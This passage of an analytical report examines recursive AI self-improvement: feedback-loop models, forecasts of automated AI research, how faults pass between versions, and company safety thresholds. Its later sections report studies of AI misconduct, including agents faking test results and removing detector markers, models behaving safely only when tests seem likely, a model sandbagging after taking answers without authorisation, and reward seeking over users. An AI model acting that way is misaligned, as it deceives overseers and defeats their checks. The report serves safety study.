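These results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the potential gain and the positions of AGI and superintelligence are arbitrary. But the simulation shows that feedback can matter a lot without becoming self-amplifying. With a potential gain of 0.5, R stays far below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but the lead gained during this brief acceleration persists.

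In every case, R eventually falls because the remaining improvements get too hard. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and start another burst, so progress might come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own, and each improvement in one leads to an improvement 0.4 times as large in the other. Together they have an R of 1.1, though neither would pass 1 alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three such laboratories that share their results freely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even though they put in 20 per cent less research effort than laboratories that keep most results to themselves, which take 6.1 years. A threshold applied only to individual companies could miss this kind of acceleration.

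### Where grounding enters the equations

Grounding can strengthen the loop by letting more good changes survive. In Burtsev's terms, a reliable check raises the surviving share and therefore R.

Physical grounding can also provide data for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input and discuss the argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. A model can practise programming almost without limit because computers can check the results, but it can't learn how a banana slides across a table by testing its code. Without data from the physical world, better algorithms may do little for practical skills, and the gap between narrow and broad capability will grow. Physical grounding therefore seems to matter more for how broad an acceleration is than for whether it starts.

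But grounding also takes time. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research effort is added. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, it can grow by at most 1.2² = 1.44 times a year. Suppose physical tests raise R to 1.5 but stretch the cycle to two years. The yearly limit then falls to the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22 times, even though each cycle allows more growth.

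If the software-only loop instead has an R of 0.9, its gains would fade, and only the system with physical tests could sustain an acceleration, though it might be a slow one. In the equations, this report's opening claim roughly means that grounding pushes R past 1. Nobody has measured R for either kind of loop, however. Current AI research also already gets digital feedback from real training runs, so a company would have to show that physical feedback adds enough to make up for the time physical tests take.

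### When AI pays for its own chips

All the results so far hold the supply of chips fixed or treat it as an outside input. But if AI earns money that pays for more chips, and those chips produce better AI, the chip supply becomes part of the feedback loop. Useful AI products can also generate more data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop. If research feedback has 0.6 of the strength needed for growth to accelerate, the economic loops need to supply only the other 0.4.

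With the paper's values, and assuming that chips account for two-thirds of research spending, the gap closes if each index point raises the income available for chips by about 4 per cent. That seems quite possible for a company whose revenue triples each year. However, much of that growth comes from people adopting existing AI, and the leading companies still get most of their money from investors. The industry as a whole also can't buy more chips than the factories produce, although one company can outbid others for them.

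For now, the economy as a whole looks far from reaching 4 per cent per point. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about the combined loops. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. As with the earlier equation, the infinity only means that the model breaks down at some point. They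 find that bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The simulation starts with fully automated software research, so it doesn't show how to reach that point. But its results suggest that a little automation elsewhere could have a large effect, and some of the work to be automated is physical. The strongest version of Schmidhuber's case for AI with a body is that robots able to build chip factories and power stations would relieve shortages that software can't.

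The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because companies have to get permits, raise money and build things. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because local residents opposed them.

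## Forecasts and what they assume

Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over its own development, partly because they disagree about which part of the work is hardest to automate. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says the hardest part is having new ideas. In May, he estimated a 30 per cent chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2027, and a chance of 60 per cent or more by the end of 2028.

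### New ideas as the limit

Clark thinks AI can already do much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it. On CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they train small models to do better on other benchmarks. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that professional researchers trained.

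Clark gives 2027 a lower probability because AI had not yet shown much originality. When mathematicians tried a Gemini model on around 700 of Paul Erdős's problems, they got 13 solutions and considered one interesting. Clark thinks uncreative AI could still improve itself through methodical engineering, but more slowly. He is unusually clear about what would count against his forecast. If it hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

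His evidence on originality was out of date within months. By November, an OpenAI system had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but results like this changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

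Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as proofs of conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, so it would gain a lot from a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas.

This comparison leaves out that checking a full-scale training method takes far more resources than checking a formal proof. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. The results in mathematics are therefore stronger evidence that AI can solve hard problems than that it can choose good ones.

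### Extending the recent speedup

Many of the November forecasts start from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would produce better models sooner. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. She had not seen the unredacted METR report, and she describes her estimate of a tenfold speedup for researchers as very uncertain.

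Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, they all thought it likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

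They used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match today's speedup | February 2027 |
| A straight line through recent gains in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The recent rise in how much each capability-index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| The trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
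| The trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The first date gets later if the model also has to match the smaller speedup estimated for May. More importantly, the methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic and on METR's interpretation of it. For example, Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Extending that trend to full automation assumes that the remaining work won't be much harder to hand over, which is doubtful if that work depends more on judgement.

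The forecasters aren't independent of each other either. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for help with modelling. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) uses an extrapolation by Greenblatt and suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent but, unless there is a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

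Surveys of wider groups have given much later dates. The expert surveys that Burtsev used to calibrate his model put human-level AI about 24 years away. The two sets of dates are hard to compare because human-level AI is a different milestone from automated AI research, and opinions have moved quickly this year.

Forecasters who now give early dates have made some recent errors, mostly by underestimating progress. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

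In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would have a 24-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, although METR's uncertainty range for the model was 5 to 66 hours. Clark reports that she then considered about 100 hours a reasonable expectation for the end of the year. METR's November update estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks, so her original forecast may prove more accurate than her revised one.

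None of these results tests whether progress will keep accelerating after AI has taken over the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes that report as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He argues that the doubling rules out the most pessimistic views about shortages of computing power, but that such shortages could still become serious later.

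### Reasons to expect a slower loop

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

Erdil thinks AI progress is limited by computing power and data from outside the models. If both stayed roughly fixed, an intelligence explosion would require AI to keep finding ways to use them more efficiently, with gains of many orders of magnitude before they ran out. He doesn't think the evidence for that is strong enough. Kokotajlo expects automated research to fix AI's inefficient use of data fairly quickly, among other problems. Models could then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

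One of Erdil's earlier arguments has failed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a May 2026 essay, describes his argument that if intelligence were enough, models as knowledgeable as OpenAI's o3 would already be making new discoveries in mathematics and science, which didn't seem to be happening. Models are now making such discoveries, at least in mathematics. Erdil had also listed abilities that might each need a further breakthrough, including staying coherent over long tasks, common sense and interaction with the real world. Models have improved greatly at long tasks, but there is much less evidence on real-world interaction.

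The same essay describes several other objections:

- Arun Rao argues that automating parts of AI research is different from running the whole process. He points to ProgramBench, which asks models to recreate entire programs such as the database SQLite. In May, no model had fully completed a task, though the best one got most of the way on most of them. The essay's reply is that models have repeatedly mastered "impossible" benchmarks within months, which is a good reason not to rest the argument on one.
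- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think AI still lacks important abilities such as memory and continual learning. Hassabis still thinks people could build human-level AI by 2030. LeCun considers language models a dead end and has started a laboratory to work on world models.
- Séb Krier of Google DeepMind expects energy supplies, the speed of robotic manufacturing and slow-moving institutions to hold back any explosion.

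Continual learning could matter a great deal for most jobs without being necessary for automating AI research. As the essay points out, a model could be poor at almost everything else and still be good at improving algorithms. Krier's objection also applies mainly outside the laboratory. It is a good reason to doubt that a software explosion would transform factories within a year, but it doesn't show that the software loop itself needs physical experience.

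Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that the missing ability is flexible reasoning, which lets people apply what they learn in one field to another. It also notes that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The best time horizon it could cite at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Agents have since begun to design experiments, which weakens that part of the objection, but the rest still largely holds.

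### Four routes to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, ask what could happen after AI reaches human level. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Such a system could come from scaling up human-level AI, a new type of AI, large groups of cooperating agents or recursive improvement, and several of these could happen at once.

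AI could advance rapidly without recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a thousandfold in three years. These are the trends of the past decade, and most of that progress happened before AI did much of the research.

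Recursive improvement could make the growth rate itself rise. Genewein and colleagues call indefinite growth of this kind a strong assumption. They expect obstacles in a finite world to eventually slow growth, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when. Each equal gain in capability might require ten times as much computing power as the last, so even exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear gains. More capable models might cost far more to run. Good training data could also run out, though data from agents acting in simulators and the real world might replace it.

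In that last case, grounding would keep progress going by supplying data, a smaller role than Foster-McBride gives it. The report doesn't cover forecasts about general robotics or give a date for superintelligence. It concludes that continued acceleration can't be ruled out.

### Foster-McBride's five predictions

Foster-McBride ended his October 2025 essay with five predictions. The most relevant is that self-optimising embodied agents will become 25 to 50 per cent more efficient than static ones within six months of deployment, but will need three to five times as much safety monitoring to prevent specification gaming.

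He doesn't define efficiency, so whether his prediction holds can depend on the measure used. On the first test set, Yang and Xu's simulated arm completed 83 to 88 per cent more attempts with the two main harnesses from the final procedure than with the starting harness, which exceeds the prediction. But each attempt took as long or slightly longer, which falls short of it. Four of the improved harnesses cut the number of requests per task by 14 to 25 per cent, which just about reaches the bottom of the predicted range.

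Practice with RECAP raised physical robots' hourly output by 50 per cent or more, though people labelled the attempts. None of the robot studies described earlier ran a self-improving robot for six months alongside an unchanged one. The predicted gain is plausible, and perhaps too low, but nobody has tested it as stated.

The monitoring half is too vague to score, because it could refer to staff time, sensors or the number of tests. A general multiplier of three to five also makes little sense, because the right amount of monitoring depends on how rare the hazard is. One of Yang and Xu's harnesses touched the table about once in 100 attempts. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one contact, a team would need about 300 attempts, roughly four times the 72 used in validation. For a hazard ten times rarer, it would need about 3,000, or roughly 42 times the validation number.

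The other four predictions are no easier to score:

- By 2027, language models with world models will beat pure language models by 40 to 60 per cent on tests of physical reasoning, given 50 to 200 hours of real-world experience. Elsewhere in the essay, the figure is 30 to 50 per cent after 100 hours. The nearest evidence is the relative gain of 40 per cent that the block-pushing robots made with 60 to 80 station-hours of practice, but that was on a robot task and the comparison wasn't with a pure language model.
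- Within two years, robots that learn from data on many kinds of robot will succeed at 80 per cent or more of household manipulation tasks, up from 50 per cent. The deadline is October 2027, and there is no agreed list of tasks. The choice of tasks could decide the result, since RECAP's T-shirt folding is already well above 80 per cent and the best vision-language-action model on RoboDojo is well below it.
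- Digital grounding will be enough for 70 to 80 per cent of the practical reasoning tasks that people value. This has no deadline, no list of tasks and no way to weigh one task against another, so it can't be scored. It also concedes that most valuable reasoning doesn't need a body.
- By 2027, the gap between simulation and reality for soft objects such as cloth will "shrink" from 40–60 per cent to 70–85 per cent, then level off. Those numbers go up, so he presumably means the success of transfer rather than the gap. RECAP's laundry results don't help, because its robots practised on real clothes. Confirming that progress has levelled off would also take several years after the deadline.

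Foster-McBride says that if the predictions fail, one must reconsider either the timeline for embodied AI or the necessity of physical grounding. A defender could therefore always revise the timeline and continue to hold that grounding is necessary. The predictions also don't test his claim that self-optimisation speeds up progress only after grounding, because none of them compares self-improving systems with and without feedback from real outcomes.

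### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement comes from different definitions of the term. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says it is in its "early-to-middle stages" because current AI speeds up the development of future AI. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, agrees that a crude form has begun. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses the term for an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which then does the same. A company where people choose the goals and Claude writes most of the code meets that definition only partly, at most.

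Clark made the same distinction in October 2025, writing that AI was not yet improving itself but was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American). Linch could accept this description and still say that recursive self-improvement had begun. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, which is a fair question when the thing improving is a company with thousands of chips and a large staff.

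The forecast dates also refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's 2027 is for automating AI research, while Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, so they disagree by less than the 13-year gap suggests. Mowshowitz lists other milestones that people mix up, such as the first visible effects on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change course.

But when Erdil and Kokotajlo answer the same question about a software-only explosion in the next three years, their answers still differ by a factor of at least two and a half. They disagree about a factual question, which is how far AI can raise its own efficiency without more chips and outside data. Evidence could settle it fairly soon if Anthropic's pace keeps rising much faster than its computing power, or stops rising. The earliest date in the AI Futures Project's table is less than three months away.

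## How faults pass from one version to the next

Many AI systems already build on their own earlier versions and inherit the faults of those versions along with the improvements. Unlike a fault in an ordinary program, which stays the same until someone fixes it, a fault in a self-improving system can affect which later changes the system makes and keeps.

### Keeping the fault with the gain

Suppose a coding agent gets faster because it stops checking its programs for security holes. The fault could spread like this:

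1. The improvement procedure tests the change. The score rises because the agent finishes more tasks, and none of the tests cover security.
2. The procedure keeps the change, along with its hidden cost.
3. The next version starts without the security check. It writes insecure programs, which become examples for later learning.
4. If the new version also judges changes, it may let through others that weaken security further.

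The problem gets much worse if the fault itself raises the score. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed changes contain a hidden fault. If faults don't affect the score, about 5 per cent of accepted changes will also be faulty, and after 20 accepted changes there is a 64 per cent chance that the system has at least one fault. But if faulty changes score higher because they save time, the procedure might accept half of them and only a tenth of the others. Then 21 per cent of accepted changes would be faulty, and the chance of at least one fault after 20 accepted changes would be 99 per cent.

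*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the inheritance of faults as evolution within a "lineage" of successive versions. In one example, an assistant can either send a document or withhold it. If the scorer checks only whether the assistant completed the task, sending the document always earns the reward, even when the assistant should have withheld it. Over time, selection removes the versions that withhold documents when they should.

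The Darwin Gödel Machine provided an early example of specification gaming by a system that edits its own code. Some of its agents reported the results of tests they had never run. When the researchers set the system the goal of stopping this, one agent removed the markers that the detector relied on, which raised its score without solving the problem. Because the system is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, later agents could easily inherit a trick like this.

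*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied similar shortcuts in four controlled environments. Models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that automatic metrics reward, and to alter a score field they could reach. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

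### Safety lost while improving at something else

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safe agents were before and after they improved themselves at ordinary tasks. The agents did this by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

The experiments on weights included models from Absolute Zero, the self-play system that uses Python to check its answers. All the self-trained models became less safe. The team also ran the self-play for 200 steps on two models and gave them harmful requests every 10 steps to test their safety. Safety declined gradually, although the practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful. These comparisons don't show how much of the decline came from self-play, because ordinary further training can also weaken a model's refusals.

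Another system learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks chosen to match its recent failures. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this practice, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the websites.

Safety can also decline without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that had worked. When given those notes, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

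The workflow experiment shows how an apparently harmless improvement can do this. A search program spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve programming problems. The best workflow made three independent attempts and then chose among them. This is a sensible way to write better code, and someone reading the workflow would have found nothing suspicious in it. But when asked to write malware, it chose an attempt with working communication to an attacker's server over one that merely printed a message, because the working version was more detailed. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

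Tools can become dangerous when an agent reuses them. In one test, an agent wrote a tool for unpacking archive files, then had to use it on an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across 25 such cases and eight models, agents behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was secure but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Testing each tool only when the agent creates it would therefore miss many of these failures.

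Shao and colleagues tried some simple remedies. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. They also added a safety instruction at the step where the workflow chose a solution, which raised its refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent. Each remedy reversed only about a quarter of the earlier drop in refusal rate. Extra safety training for one of the Absolute Zero models raised its safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original score. Stronger remedies might do better, but these results suggest that safe behaviour is easier to lose than to restore.

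### When real consequences teach the wrong lesson

In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent learned from its memory of 100 rounds with simulated users. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

By Silver and Sutton's definition, the customer's rating was a grounded reward, because it came after the customer had experienced the result. The rating accurately showed that the customer was pleased, but it left out the cost to the company. The agent's judgement got worse even though it had learned from the consequences of its actions.

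The team also wrote 40 test cases with records of past successes, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the action with the best record ahead of the user's or company's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did so without the records. The researchers designed the records to make a shortcut tempting, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in practice.

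A program that crashes or a cup that falls can still expose an error that a model judging its own work misses. But real consequences help only with the errors they reveal to the system. Python checked the Absolute Zero models' answers throughout training, but those checks gave no signal that the models were becoming less safe.

Feedback may also arrive too late or reach someone else. An agent that leaks a customer's data can complete its task and receive full marks, even though the customer is harmed months later. Physical harm may be impossible to undo, and a robot may not detect it, as with the simulated arm whose tools could not measure the part of the finger that touched the table. Grounding therefore makes a system better at whatever the feedback rewards, including shortcuts, but does not by itself make the system wise.

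### Learning to please the grader

"Give refunds" is a narrow shortcut. A much more general one is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions, so the two are hard to tell apart.

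To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

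The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

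The later version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn a reward. When it believed honesty would be rewarded, it broke fewer promises than the early version, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. The documents made honesty more prominent under both conditions, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either figure alone.

The same trend appeared in conflicts over harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not just become more sensitive to everyone's preferences.

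Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning spreads a behaviour. After each batch of attempts, a behaviour becomes more likely in proportion to

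share of attempts that show it × its average advantage

The advantage is how much better an attempt scores than other attempts at the same task. The report fitted a related equation for the reward on a single training run. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

This rule helps explain why varied training could encourage reward seeking. Suppose a model learns in several environments, each with the same number of tasks. A trick that works in only one environment appears in 10 per cent of attempts there, while reward seeking appears in 1 per cent of attempts in every environment. Both have the same advantage whenever they appear.

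With five environments, the trick makes up 2 per cent of all attempts, so training strengthens it twice as much as reward seeking. With 100 environments, the trick makes up 0.1 per cent, so training strengthens reward seeking ten times as much as the trick.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that reward seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

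But many desirable abilities, such as careful reasoning and arithmetic, also work across environments. They would benefit from variety in the same way, so a model could become more general without caring about its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward seeking is only one of several motives that selection could favour, and that AIs probably won't develop any of them in a clear-cut form. The o3 experiment shows that reward seeking can grow during training, but it doesn't test this explanation because it didn't vary the number of environments.

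Evidence also conflicts on whether learning to cheat leads to broader problems. Anthropic found that models which discovered ways to cheat in its coding environments also became misaligned, acting against their developers' intentions on unrelated tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, found some of this effect outside Anthropic's training systems. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, as its title indicates, found cheating without severe misalignment, so a fault in one skill doesn't always become a general one.

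The same article lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable there. Inoculation prompting is meant to make the model less likely to learn that it should deceive people. Højmark and colleagues caution that it can still have undesirable effects in new situations.

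Reward seeking may be especially hard to train away. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying in one setting, it may learn only that graders punish lying there. It would then stop lying in that setting but continue elsewhere, and later versions could inherit this pattern.

A model might try to influence what its successors inherit. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action could make similar actions more likely after training. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with harmful goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to keep those goals.

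None of these studies followed a system's values as it rewrote its own improvement procedure many times. Shao and colleagues' longest experiments lasted 200 training steps and 100 customer interactions, and people designed the training that produced o3. There is good evidence that faults can build up during self-improvement, but very little about how values would change over dozens of generations.

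### Safeguards across versions

Zhou and colleagues propose several safeguards for robots that improve themselves. Researchers have tested parts of this scheme, but there is little evidence on how well safety holds up when the improvement procedure itself changes.

A self-improving system can be given rules it can't edit. For example, a robot might be free to rewrite its braking code but not the requirement to stop before it reaches a person. The strongest results come from a method by Fulton and Platzer, which revises a robot's controller together with a mathematical proof that the controller is safe. The proof holds only if at least one of the world models being considered is accurate, and the method covers only certain kinds of update.

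A protected rule can also become ineffective if the system can change how it measures compliance. Suppose the rule limits the estimated risk of a collision to 1 per cent. A robot that retrains its risk estimator could satisfy the rule by making the estimates too low.

If a system revises its own verifier, the part that decides which changes to keep, Zhou and colleagues propose using an evaluator outside the system's control to compare the systems that the old and new verifiers accept. They would set the safety criteria before the comparison.

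Outside tests work less well on a model that recognises them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reward seeking also makes good results harder to interpret. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on beneficial traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, and the models improved on most of more than 50 alignment benchmarks. This training is a promising remedy, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders want could also score well.

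Zhou and colleagues treat accepting a change, which lets later versions inherit it, as a separate step from releasing it for physical use under stated conditions. Some existing systems do part of this. Before accepting a change, RPG and HarnessPAI retest the robot on tasks it could already do. KnowBody suspends rules that depend on outdated estimates of the robot's body until it has rechecked them.

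A system that keeps its old skills may still become unsafe. In simulations where conditions changed over time, Coursey and colleagues found that reducing forgetting didn't reliably keep robots safe, and that heavier penalties for unsafe behaviour could make them worse at their tasks.

Small risks also add up over many updates. If δₖ is an upper limit on the chance of harm in round k, then over K rounds

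chance of any harm ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

With a limit of 1 per cent per round, the total over 50 rounds could be as high as 50 per cent. To guarantee a total below 1 per cent, the average limit would have to be below 0.02 per cent per round. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 trials without harm for each update. At two minutes each, these trials would take about 500 hours of robot time, and they can themselves cause harm.

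Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest retesting only what an update could have affected. If a robot gets a new camera, the safety checks that rely on vision need new evidence, but a test of its motor limits may still be valid. This would save a lot of time, but it depends on knowing what the update affects. That can be hard to know, as with the harmless-looking workflow that made agents more willing to write malware.

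A team can easily restore an earlier version of a system if it has kept the old code and weights, but this doesn't undo damage such as a broken gripper or data that an agent has leaked. Some robots have a backup controller that takes over when the main one becomes unsafe, but it must act while the robot can still recover.

The team also has to know which version to restore. The customer-service agent went wrong suddenly, so going back to round 50 would probably have removed the fault. The Absolute Zero models got worse gradually, so there was no obvious last safe version, and only regular safety tests could show how far back to go. The team would also need to correct the stored experience. If the refund and its high rating stay in the customer-service agent's memory, the restored version may learn the same behavior again.

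## Thresholds, outside tests and limits on pace

Careful testing between versions takes time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend. The leading AI companies have therefore tried to define in advance how much self-improvement would require stronger safeguards.

### How fast is too fast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would meet it with models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It would also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

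- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

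Doubling the overall pace of progress through better algorithms alone would require more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. In the policy's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would ordinarily take three years.

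A July 2026 revision clarified that AI could contribute a great deal without crossing this threshold. Suppose harder problems would have halved the pace of progress, but AI makes up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue. This makes sense for detecting an explosion, but less sense for deciding when AI systems that do research need closer supervision, because a company could come to depend on them long before progress sped up.

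Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, draw the line elsewhere:

| Company and level | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, or AI could replace all its researchers | More security, monitoring and outside review |
| Google DeepMind, lower | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
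| Google DeepMind, upper | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with tighter security still |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | Halt development until suitable safeguards are defined |

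A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower threshold, but would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup. Only the fivefold threshold explicitly requires a halt, and that rule may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

### What crossing the line requires

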